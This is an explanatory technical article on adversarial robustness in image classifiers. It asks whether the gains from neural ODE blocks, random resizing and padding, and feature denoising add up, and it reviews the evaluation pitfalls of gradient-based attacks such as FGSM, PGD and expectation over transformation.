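# Combining time-invariant ODE blocks, input randomisation and feature denoising: do the robustness gains add up?

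## What would it mean for the gains of separate defences to add up?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its input to cause a mistake. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "car" or "lizard". A change too faint for a person to notice can change the label, and an input altered to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. In one case from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a standard network labelled a digital clock a "space heater" after an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 16 steps on a scale of 256.

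Many proposed defences are modules that a designer can insert into an existing network. One resizes and pads the image at random before it enters the network. Another, the neural ODE block, computes its output by solving a differential equation. A third filters noise out of the network's internal features. Each has raised accuracy under attack in its designers' tests, and they act at different places in the network, so a designer might combine them and hope that the gains add up. Testing whether they do requires a definition of "gain", which depends on how researchers measure robustness.

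### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

An attacker without limits could replace the picture with another one, so tests set a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the usual rule is that no pixel's value may change by more than $\epsilon$. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel by up to eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

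Tests also have to specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that designers cannot reasonably expect the workings of a defence to stay secret, which is a reason to assume the attacker knows this much. A black-box attacker sees at most the network's outputs or some of its training data.

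The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel once, by the full budget, in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. If a unit has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if each pixel changes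 only slightly. FGSM caused an error rate of 89.4% on one of their handwritten-digit networks, with a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM uses a single linear approximation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary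 and adversarially trained networks, though. All three modules change the architecture, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence which does this is likely to change how well gradient-only attacks perform.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. (Some papers start only from images the network got right before the attack, which raises the figure, so numbers from different papers need care.)

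The standard way to raise robust accuracy without a new module is adversarial training, in which the designer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network on them. Mądry and colleagues write it as a game between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in the original evaluation. That accuracy is modest, but other researchers tried to disprove the result and failed, which was unusual for defences of the period.

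### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

If an attack finds a change within the budget that makes the network mislabel an image, the network is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, there may be no such change, or the attack may have missed it. The share of images still labelled correctly after the attack can therefore overstate robustness but cannot understate it, apart from sampling noise. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, state formally that a suboptimal perturbation yields an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

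Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give the shortfall a name. They call the true worst-case loss minus the loss under a particular attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. In terms of accuracy:

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + obscurity gap

The gap is zero for a perfect attack and positive for any attack that misses some adversarial examples. A module can therefore raise the measured figure by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for this attack to find. The second effect can account for nearly all of the measured gain. On ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, Uesato and colleagues measured 36% robust accuracy for the random resizing and padding defence under an evaluation like the original one, and under 1% with a stronger attack at the same budget.

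One way this happens is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. FGSM and PGD both use the gradient, so both can fail against such a network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three causes that designers build in, sometimes unintentionally. An operation may have no usable derivative, random transformations may make any single gradient a poor guide to the average one, or the computation may be so deep that gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness, all from one 2018 machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on such effects. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

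Those attacks were adaptive, meaning they were designed for the particular defence under test. An adaptive attacker works out why the standard method fails against that defence and fixes it, for example by replacing an unusable derivative with an approximation. Carlini and colleagues think results against non-adaptive attacks have very limited value. They are even more critical of testing with FGSM alone, which its inventors never meant as a serious test of robustness.

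Networks can mask their gradients to different degrees. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) rejects a binary view of masking, and *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) allows for defences that combine masking with a real improvement in robustness. By the equation above, the measured gain from adding a module is the change in true robust accuracy plus the change in the obscurity gap. If a module raises measured robust accuracy by 20 points, the true increase may be 20 points, 5 or none, and a single attack is not enough to distinguish these cases.

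### Where the three modules sit

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, supply the network in which the three modules meet. It has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a stack of feature maps, then a middle part that transforms those maps, then a classifier that turns the result into a label. With all the modules in place, the order would be:

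image → **random resizing and padding** → feature extractor → **ODE block** → **denoising filter** → classifier → label

The randomisation layers come from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). They resize the image and surround it with a random border of zeros before any other processing. The ODE block replaces the middle part of the network. Yan and colleagues use a time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE), whose dynamics don't depend explicitly on time and whose training penalises changes in its state after the output time. The denoising filter replaces each feature with a weighted average of features elsewhere in the map. Yan and colleagues place a single filter just before the classifier, while the Xie and colleagues paper that introduced the filter spread four through a much larger network and trained the whole network with adversarial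 training.

The plain comparison network has the same feature extractor and classifier, but uses ordinary convolutional layers and a shortcut connection in place of the ODE block. Yan and colleagues paired TisODE with each of the other two modules separately. They claim it works "in conjunction" with them, which leaves open how much of each gain remains when they are combined.

### Two yardsticks

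Yan and colleagues do not define a measure of additivity, so the two yardsticks here are definitions chosen for the purpose. Take two modules, A and B, and write $a_0$ for the robust accuracy of the plain network, $a_A$ and $a_B$ for the networks with one module each, and $a_{AB}$ for the network with both. The gain of A is $a_A - a_0$, the gain of B is $a_B - a_0$, and the combined gain is $a_{AB} - a_0$. The interaction is the combined gain minus the two separate gains:

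$$I = (a_{AB} - a_0) - (a_A - a_0) - (a_B - a_0) = a_{AB} - a_A - a_B + a_0$$

A value of zero means the gains add exactly. A negative value means they overlap, and a positive value means the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains.

The formula needs four networks with the same training, test images and budget, and attacks of comparable strength on each. Gains from separate papers can't be added together because the experiments differ too much. The denoising work used adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, while Yan and colleagues tested their combinations on digits, with random noise added during training. The interaction is also harder to measure than the individual accuracies. If each of the four accuracies varies independently between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction has a standard deviation of 4 points, so a value of −3 would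 be little evidence of a real interaction.

Another weakness of addition is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the plain network keeps 40% accuracy under attack, A alone raises it to 60% and B alone raises it to 70%. The gains are 20 and 30 points, so addition predicts 90% for the two combined. If A and B had each reached 75%, addition would predict 110%, and the interaction would be negative however well the modules worked together.

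A yardstick that respects the ceiling works with errors. Write $e = 100\% - a$ for the error under attack. The rule is

$$e_{AB} = \frac{e_A \times e_B}{e_0}$$

In the invented case, the plain network misclassifies 60% of images, the network with A 40% and the network with B 30%. So A leaves two thirds of the original errors, and B leaves half. If B also halves the errors that remain after A is applied, the combined network keeps one third of the original errors. It then misclassifies 20% of all images, which gives an accuracy of 80%.

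The ten-point gap between 90% and 80% can be read as double counting. Suppose A corrects a third of the images that fool the plain network, and B corrects half. If they do so independently, their corrections overlap on a sixth of those images (10% of the whole test set), and addition counts that overlap twice. Addition is right only if A and B correct entirely different images. In general, the error rule corresponds to an interaction of minus the product of the two gains divided by the baseline error, here −(20 × 30)/60 = −10. Two unrelated modules would therefore produce a modestly negative interaction, which is no sign that they interfere with each other.

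The error rule is still only a reference point, because real attackers craft new perturbations against the combined network rather than keeping them fixed as the defender adds modules. An image that A protected on its own may not stay protected.

### Three things "they stack" can mean

People who say that two defences stack may mean any of three things, and the invented case shows how these differ. Each row below gives a different hypothetical result for the combined network, with all differences in percentage points.

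| Combined accuracy | Against the plain network (40%) | Against the better single module (70%) | Interaction | Against the error rule (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | +25 | −5 | −25 | −15 |
| 75% | +35 | +5 | −15 | −5 |
| 80% | +40 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 90% | +50 | +20 | 0 | +10 |

The weakest claim is that the combination beats the plain network. It holds in every row, including the one at 65%, where the network would do better without A. Adding a defence can make a network less robust in practice too. Of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested, four lowered the robust accuracy of the already robust networks they were supposed to improve.

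A more useful claim is that the combination beats the better of the two modules alone. A designer needs to know this before using both, and it seems the natural reading of Carlini and colleagues' request that anyone combining defences argue why they combine usefully. The claim holds from the second row down. The strongest claim, that the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains, holds only at 90%.

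The upper-bound problem affects all three claims. Every measured accuracy includes an obscurity gap, so the measured interaction is the true interaction plus a corresponding sum of the four gaps. Suppose the four networks have accuracies of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90% under a weak attack, and zero under a strong one. The gains add perfectly under the weak attack. They also add under the strong one, but only because they are all zero. An interaction therefore means little until adaptive attacks have shown how much of each separate gain is real.

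## How does a time-invariant ODE block resist perturbations?

Yan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect an ODE block to resist perturbations. The paths that features follow through the block constrain one another, so a small change at the start should lead to a small change at the end. This reasoning applies only to a narrow set of perturbations. Their networks were harder to fool in tests, but on the digit datasets most of the improvement came from the plain ODE block and little from the changes that turn it into TisODE.

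### From residual blocks to a differential equation

Many image classifiers consist largely of residual blocks. A residual block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

$$z_{n+1} = z_n + f(z_n)$$

Here $z$ is the state, meaning all the numbers in the feature maps at that point in the network, and $f$ is a small group of trained layers. Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, write the same update with a step size $h$ in front of the correction:

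$$z_{n+1} = z_n + h f(z_n)$$

With $h = 1$ this is a residual block. It is also Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve a differential equation: compute the current direction of motion, move a short distance in that direction, and repeat. As the steps get smaller and more numerous, with the total time held fixed, the sequence of states approaches a smooth curve that satisfies

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z(t), t), \qquad z(0) = z_{\text{in}}, \qquad z_{\text{out}} = z(T)$$

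A network block that computes its output this way is called a neural ODE. Training adjusts the weights in $f$, which determine how fast and in what direction the state moves at each point.

Yan and colleagues set $T = 1$ and take ten Euler steps of 0.1, using the same weights at every step. The layers in $f$ also receive the time $t$ as an extra channel alongside the feature maps. They call a network with this plain block an ODENet. The comparison network, a conventional convolutional neural network (CNN), sends the features through a single residual block instead. The ODENet is therefore a residual network that applies one block ten times and scales each correction by 0.1, so theorems about smooth curves describe it only approximately.

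### Curves that cannot cross

Suppose $f$ is continuous in time and satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which means there is a constant $C$ (the Lipschitz constant) such that, for any two states, the difference in $f$ is at most $C$ times the distance between them. Then, by a standard theorem, two solutions that start at different points never meet. If they did, the equation would have two different solutions through the meeting point, and the Lipschitz condition allows only one.

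Yan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a state that is a single number. Take a clean image whose feature starts at $z_1(0)$, and two neighbours that start just below and just above it, at $z_2(0)$ and $z_3(0)$. Since the curves cannot cross, they keep their order, and the clean curve stays sandwiched between the other two. An attacker who shifts the clean feature by less than the distance to either neighbour gets a new curve $\tilde z_1$ that also stays in the sandwich, so

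$$|\tilde z_1(T) - z_1(T)| \le |z_3(T) - z_2(T)|$$

In an ODE block, a perturbed input's output stays between its neighbours' outputs, so the attack fails if the classifier gives everything in that range the same label. Yan and colleagues think a CNN has no such bound, and they conclude that ODENets are intrinsically robust.

The inequality is correct, but it is useful only if the two neighbours finish close together, which the theorem does not guarantee. Under $dz/dt = 3z$, no two curves cross, yet the gap between any two grows about twentyfold by $T = 1$. The ordering also disappears once the state has more than one number. In a plane, a curve can leave the space between two others without touching either. The state in the MNIST network of Yan and colleagues has roughly ten thousand numbers at this point (64 feature maps, each about half the height and width of the 28-pixel image), so a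 curve can drift away from its neighbours without crossing them.

It's not even clear that non-crossing is the property a designer should want. A robust block should draw nearby curves together, and the theorem only forbids them from meeting. Consider $f(z) = -10z$ with an Euler step of 0.1. The first step sends every starting point to exactly zero, so the computed curves do merge, and no perturbation survives. (The block would be useless, since it also erases the image.)

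A second result, Gronwall's inequality, does limit distances in any number of dimensions:

$$\|z_1(T) - z_2(T)\| \le \|z_1(0) - z_2(0)\| \cdot e^{CT}$$

The initial difference can grow by a factor of at most $e^{CT}$. With $T = 1$, that factor is 2.7 if $C = 1$ and 148 if $C = 5$, so the bound is informative only when $C$ is small. Yan and colleagues consider it very difficult to control $C$ directly. The bound is also the same whether the flow stretches or shrinks differences. Both $dz/dt = 5z$ and $dz/dt = -5z$ have $C = 5$, but the first multiplies a perturbation by 148 and the second divides it by 148.

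The inequality also gives no reason to prefer an ODE block to a residual block. Chu and colleagues derive the matching bound for $n$ discrete steps, a growth factor of $(1 + hC)^n$, and attribute the weakness of residual networks to their step size of 1. But this factor is smaller than the ODE's $e^{nhC}$ for every positive step size, including 1. With $C = 5$, a single residual block can enlarge a difference at most sixfold, while a neural ODE with the same $f$ could enlarge it up to about 148-fold.

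Chu and colleagues also trained eleven 56-layer residual networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with step sizes from 1 down to $10^{-10}$, and attacked each with FGSM examples made on a different network. Smaller steps brought no obvious robustness, and the smallest made the networks hard to train. Because the number of layers was fixed, a smaller step also shortened the total time, so the state could change less. The experiment is therefore a poor test of continuity itself, but it is evidence against the idea that small steps are enough for robustness.

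### Deriving the steady-state loss

TisODE is an attempt to keep neighbouring outputs close without having to control $C$. The derivation has four steps.

The first is to remove time from the dynamics, so that $f$ depends only on the state:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z(t))$$

Making the ODE block time-invariant means removing the extra channel that carries $t$. The dynamics then depend only on the current state, so two trajectories that pass through the same state at different times follow the same path from there.

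The second step uses that property. Let $z_1(t)$ be the curve of a clean image, and let the perturbed state be a point that the clean curve itself reaches a little later, at time $T'$. The perturbed curve then follows the clean one with a head start:

$$\tilde z_1(t) = z_1(t + T')$$

With time-dependent dynamics this would generally be false, because the perturbed state would pass through the same points at different times and move differently.

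The third step compares the outputs. The block reads out both curves at time $T$, when the perturbed one has reached the point that the clean one will reach at $T + T'$. The difference between them is the distance the clean state would travel if it kept moving after the output time. Since $T'$ is at most $T$,

$$\|\tilde z_1(T) - z_1(T)\| = \left\|\int_T^{T+T'} f(z_1(t))\,dt\right\| \le \left\|\int_T^{2T} |f(z_1(t))|\,dt\right\|$$

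The bars around $f$ take the absolute value of each coordinate, so motion in one direction cannot cancel later motion in the opposite direction. The right-hand side depends only on the clean curve, so the designer can compute it without knowing the attack.

The last step is to make the right-hand side small by training. Yan and colleagues sum it over the $N$ training samples and call the result the steady-state loss:

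$$L_{\text{ss}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \int_T^{2T} |f(z_i(t))|\,dt \right\|$$

They add this loss to the training objective with a weight of 0.1. To compute it, the solver has to continue past the output time $T$ to $2T$, which doubles the number of solver steps during training if the step size stays the same. At test time the network can still stop at $T$. A low loss means the state has almost come to rest by the time it reaches the classifier, hence the name "steady state".

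### Perturbations outside the bound

The second step of the derivation assumed that the perturbed state lies further along the clean curve, as Yan and colleagues state when they define the set of states their inequality covers. But an attacker can push the features in any direction that a change of pixels can produce. In a space of ten thousand dimensions, the clean curve is one path through the neighbourhood of the starting point, and the inequality covers only the part of that path ahead of that point.

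Kang, Song and colleagues argue in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* that neither non-crossing nor the steady-state constraint guarantees robustness. Their example is $f = 0$, which keeps the features constant. No curves cross and the steady-state loss is exactly zero, but any perturbation of the features passes through the block unchanged. This is a mild failure, because the block at least does not enlarge the perturbation.

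A worse case needs only two features. Let the dynamics be

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = -5z_1, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = 3z_2$$

(here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two coordinates of one state) and let the clean image start at $(1, 0)$. The second feature stays at zero, and the first decays as $e^{-5t}$. The steady-state integral for this image is

$$\int_1^2 5e^{-5t}\,dt = e^{-5} - e^{-10} \approx 0.007$$

By the measure used in training, the image's state has almost stopped changing. If the attacker reduces the first feature by 0.1, which moves the state along the clean curve, the difference at $T = 1$ is about 0.0007, well inside the bound. If the attacker instead adds 0.1 to the second feature, the difference grows to $0.1 \times e^3$, or about 2.0, which is twice the size of the feature the clean image started with.

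The dynamics do not depend on time, the curves never cross, and the steady-state integral on the clean curve is tiny, so the example has every property in the argument. Coarse solver steps don't stop the perturbation from growing either. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 multiply the second feature by $1.3^{10}$, or about 14, so the perturbation still reaches 1.4. The argument lacks a requirement that the flow contract in directions away from the clean curve, which is roughly what Kang and colleagues add in their own variant, SODEF.

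This example refutes a guarantee, but the steady-state loss may still be useful in practice, and there is fairly good reason to think that training would avoid such an extreme flow. Yan and colleagues train TisODE on noisy copies of the images as well as the originals, and they define the loss as a sum over the training set. If a noisy copy started at $(1, 0.1)$ in the example, its steady-state integral would be about 38, compared with 0.007 for the clean image. Even at a weight of 0.1, minimising the loss would strongly favour removing the growing direction. Each noisy copy constrains the same $f$ along another curve.

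Random noise is a weak substitute for an attack. On MNIST, the strongest training noise has a standard deviation of 100/255, or about 0.39 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a typical pixel moves about as much as it would under an attack with a budget of 0.3. But an attack that moves all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image a distance of 8.4 in one chosen direction. The noise spreads its movement over 784 directions, so its standard deviation along any one direction fixed in advance is only 0.39. Training on noisy copies should discourage large growth in many directions at once, but it could leave a few directions where an attacker could find perturbations that still grow a lot.

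### The measured gains

Yan and colleagues tested the blocks on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed in the street) and ImgNet10 (ImageNet photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, bridges and crabs). For ImgNet10, they used 3,000 training and 300 test images per category, resized to 128 by 128 pixels. The networks are small, with about 140,000 parameters for MNIST and SVHN and 280,000 for ImgNet10.

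The CNN and the ODENet have nearly the same number of parameters and train under the same settings. Yan and colleagues trained each network three times with different random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. All the networks use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The ODE argument applies only after the features enter the block, so Yan and colleagues rely on weight decay to keep the feature extractor from turning a small change in pixels into a large change in features.

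Yan (2022) includes the same experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*. The CNN, ODENet and TisODE networks had similar accuracy on clean images, around 99.5% on MNIST, 95% on SVHN and 80% on ImgNet10, so the differences under attack don't simply reflect a better classifier. Yan calculates each robust accuracy only over images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so a reported 14.5% on ImgNet10 corresponds to roughly 12% of all test images.

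The results below are for models trained on clean and noisy images and attacked with PGD. Yan and colleagues state the attack budgets but not the number of PGD steps, so it is hard to judge how thorough the attack was. The last two columns split the gain over the CNN, in percentage points, into the part from the plain ODE block and the part from turning it into TisODE.

| Dataset and PGD budget | CNN (%) | ODENet (%) | TisODE (%) | Gain from ODE block | Further gain from TisODE |
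|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 32.9 ± 3.7 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 67.4 ± 1.5 | 31.8 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.0 ± 0.2 | 13.2 ± 1.0 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 32.4 ± 0.4 | 50.9 ± 1.3 | 52.0 ± 0.9 | 18.5 | 1.1 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 14.0 ± 0.5 | 27.2 ± 1.4 | 28.2 ± 0.3 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| ImgNet10, 3/255 | 28.6 ± 1.5 | 29.8 ± 0.4 | 31.1 ± 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| ImgNet10, 5/255 | 11.2 ± 1.2 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 14.5 ± 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

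On both digit datasets, the plain ODE block accounts for over 90% of the gain. TisODE adds another 0.2 to 2.7 points, but each network was trained only three times, so a difference of 0.2 or 1 point could easily be chance. On the photographs, TisODE accounts for at least half of the gain, but the total is only two or three points.

TisODE does somewhat better under FGSM. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.5, accuracy is 15.8% for the CNN, 19.9% for the ODENet and 26.5% for TisODE, though the TisODE figure has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. In a smaller FGSM test on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and networks trained only on clean images, the CNN, ODENet and TisODE reached 24.3%, 31.2% and 33.6%. Yan and colleagues always made the two TisODE changes together, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from removing the time dependence and how much from the steady-state loss.

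When TisODE is combined with input randomisation or feature denoising, any benefit it brings probably comes mostly from the plain ODE block, and the theory behind TisODE explains little of it.

Some evidence suggests that the ODE block does more than hinder gradient-based attacks. Among networks trained only on clean images, the ODENet also handled random noise better than the CNN. On SVHN, with noise of standard deviation 35/255, the ODENet kept 78.2% accuracy and the CNN 60.9%. Adding random noise doesn't require a gradient, so gradient masking cannot explain this improvement. The ODENet seems less sensitive to perturbations on average, but this doesn't show that it resists the worst-case perturbations an attacker looks for.

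### Noise training and repeated computation

Two other comparisons in the study help to show where the ODE gain comes from. One concerns the noisy training copies. Yan and colleagues ran FGSM on networks trained with and without them, so noise training can be treated as a second defence and compared with the ODE block by the yardsticks for additivity. With a budget of 5/255 on ImgNet10, the results were:

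| ImgNet10, FGSM 5/255 | CNN | ODENet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| Trained on clean and noisy images | 40.9% | 42.0% |

Alone, the ODE block adds 7.7 points and noise training adds 12.4. Together they add 13.5, an interaction of −6.6, so the ODE block adds only about one point once the network has trained on noisy images. The error rule, under which each defence removes the same fraction of errors as it does alone, predicts 47.3% for the combination, so the overlap is larger than two unrelated defences would produce.

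The results differ on the digit datasets. On SVHN, with the same budget, the ODE block's advantage shrinks from 29.3 to 24.1 points, and the combined result is close to what the error rule predicts. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the advantage barely changes, from 18.1 to 17.3 points. These are FGSM results, so they are weak evidence of true robustness, but they show that the same block's measured gain can depend heavily on the dataset and the designer's other choices.

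The other comparison concerns computation. Even with equal numbers of parameters, the ODENet does more computation in the main experiments because it applies its middle layers ten times, while the CNN applies them once. This repetition might explain the ODENet's advantage. Yan and colleagues checked this in an appendix, using MNIST networks trained only on clean images. They gave the ODENet 20 Euler steps of 0.05 and built a residual network that applies one block 20 times with shared weights. The two networks then differ mainly in step size.

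The ODENet still came out ahead. It scored 87.5% against 81.9% under FGSM with a budget of 0.15, 53.4% against 49.7% with a budget of 0.3, and 11.8% against 4.8% under PGD with a budget of 0.2. Set beside the main experiment, though, the margins are much smaller:

| MNIST, trained on clean images | FGSM 0.15 | FGSM 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, block applied once | 63.4% | 24.0% |
| ODENet, 10 steps | 83.5% | 42.1% |
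| Residual network, block applied 20 times | 81.9% | 49.7% |
| ODENet, 20 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% |

The ODENet's lead falls from 20.1 to 5.6 points at the smaller budget and from 18.1 to 3.7 at the larger one, where the repeated residual block also beats the ten-step ODENet. Yan and colleagues give no standard deviations for the matched test, and in the main experiment the CNN's score at a budget of 0.3 varied by 8.9 points between seeds, so the exact leads are uncertain. Still, much of the ODE block's advantage over the plain CNN in this setting seems to come from applying the same layers many times, which doesn't require a differential equation.

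The PGD result in the matched test is also a reason to treat the FGSM results with caution. The 20-step ODENet kept 53.4% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, but only 11.8% under PGD with a smaller budget of 0.2.

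## How do input randomisation and feature denoising work, and what does each achieve alone?

Random resizing and padding raised a network's accuracy against one attack from 0% to 98% in its designers' tests, but a better attack reduced it to zero again. Feature denoising added only about three percentage points to the accuracy of a network that was already fairly robust, but this gain held in a much harder test. Cihang Xie is the first author of the main paper on each method.

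### Resizing and padding at random

In the randomisation paper, Xie and colleagues start from a weakness of attacks that take many steps. Such an attack tunes its perturbation to one exact network, so a small change in the size or position of the picture may spoil the tuning. Their defence puts two layers in front of an existing ImageNet classifier, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels:

1. Draw a whole number $r$ between 299 and 330 at random, and resize the image to $r$ by $r$ pixels.
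2. Put the resized image at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.

An image of side $r$ fits into the frame in $(331 - r + 1)^2$ positions, which is 1,089 for the smallest size and 4 for the largest. Over all sizes, that gives

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (331 - r + 1)^2 = 12{,}528$$

possible patterns. The network makes a new draw for every image. It needs no retraining and very little extra computation.

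Xie and colleagues tested four networks on 5,000 images that all of them classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack started at 100%. Adding the two layers lowered it to between 97.3% and 99.3%. They attacked the networks with FGSM and two multi-step methods, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W). The multi-step methods search for the smallest change that alters the label instead of changing the image by a fixed amount.

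The attackers had three levels of knowledge. Some didn't know about the random layers and attacked the original network. Others knew about them and prepared their images for one fixed pattern, or for 21 fixed patterns at once. None knew the pattern that the network would draw. These are the results for one of the networks, Inception-v3:

| Attack | No defence | Defended, attacker unaware | Defended, one fixed pattern | Defended, 21 fixed patterns |
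|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 brightness steps | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, 10 brightness steps | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The gains against DeepFool and C&W are very large, but they seem to come more from the fragility of the adversarial examples than from the robustness of the network. Both attacks look for the smallest change that succeeds, so the image ends up barely across the boundary between two labels, and almost any disturbance can push it back. In one test, Xie and colleagues allowed the image only four positions, one pixel apart, let the attacker prepare for three and used the fourth. Even with so small a shift, Inception-v3 classified 97.2% of the DeepFool images and 70.2% of the C&W images correctly.

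FGSM uses its whole budget, so its examples survive resizing better. With 21 patterns and the larger budget, the defended network scored 32.8%, against 33.0% for the undefended one. The best-informed attack in the original paper had therefore already removed the gain in that row. (The 21-pattern test used only 500 of the images, so small differences mean little.)

In the table, the one-step attack did more damage to the defended network than the multi-step attacks did. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign that an attack's gradients have stopped working, but the sign is weaker than usual here because the attacks didn't all use the same budget.

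### The pairing with an adversarially trained network

Xie and colleagues also put their layers in front of a network that had undergone ensemble adversarial training, in which the training images include adversarial examples made on several other networks. This tested two defences together, and they report all four accuracies used in the interaction formula. The plain network is Inception-ResNet-v2.

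| Attack on the randomised networks | Plain | Randomisation only | Adversarial training only | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10 steps of brightness, unaware | 61.2% | 71.3% | 90.2% | 94.3% | −6.0 |
| FGSM, 10 steps of brightness, 21 patterns | 61.2% | 64.5% | 90.2% | 87.9% | −5.6 |
| C&W, 21 patterns | 0.3% | 68.3% | 0.9% | 86.1% | +17.2 |

Against the unaware attacker, the pair does slightly better than the error rule predicts (92.8%). Against the attacker with 21 patterns, the pair scores about two points lower than adversarial training alone under FGSM, a difference within sampling error. Under C&W, the two defences appear to reinforce each other strongly. The same networks therefore show a negative or a large positive interaction, depending on the attack.

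Even the adversarially trained network's FGSM scores look suspicious, because its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 90.2% as the attack budget grew from 2 to 10 brightness steps. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a competent attack should never do worse with it. FGSM was probably following misleading gradients on this network.

Xie and colleagues entered a combination of input randomisation and ensemble adversarial training in a defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference. It came second of 107 with a normalised score of 0.924, while ensemble adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), confirms the second place. The contest attacks were black-box, and the entry differed from the defence in the paper in that it averaged the network's predictions over 30 randomisation patterns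 per image, flipped some copies and used a narrower range of sizes. Averaging over 30 draws makes the output much more predictable, so the result probably came more from resizing, which disrupts attacks prepared on other networks, than from keeping the draw secret.

### Averaging over the random draw

An attacker needs only a sample of the 12,528 patterns to mount a stronger attack. Xie and colleagues considered an attack that takes all of them into account and called it computationally impossible.

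Let $t$ be a random pattern and $t(x+\delta)$ the attacked image after resizing and padding. The attacker cannot know which $t$ the network will draw, so the sensible aim is a perturbation that raises the loss on average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

To use PGD, the attacker needs the gradient of this average. The average is a finite sum over patterns, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

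$$\nabla_\delta \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_\delta L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_\delta L(\theta, t_j(x+\delta), y)$$

Once a pattern is fixed, the attacker can differentiate through the resizing and padding. At each step, the attacker draws $k$ fresh patterns, computes a gradient for each, and uses the average to update the image. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make adversarial examples that keep working when photographed from another angle.

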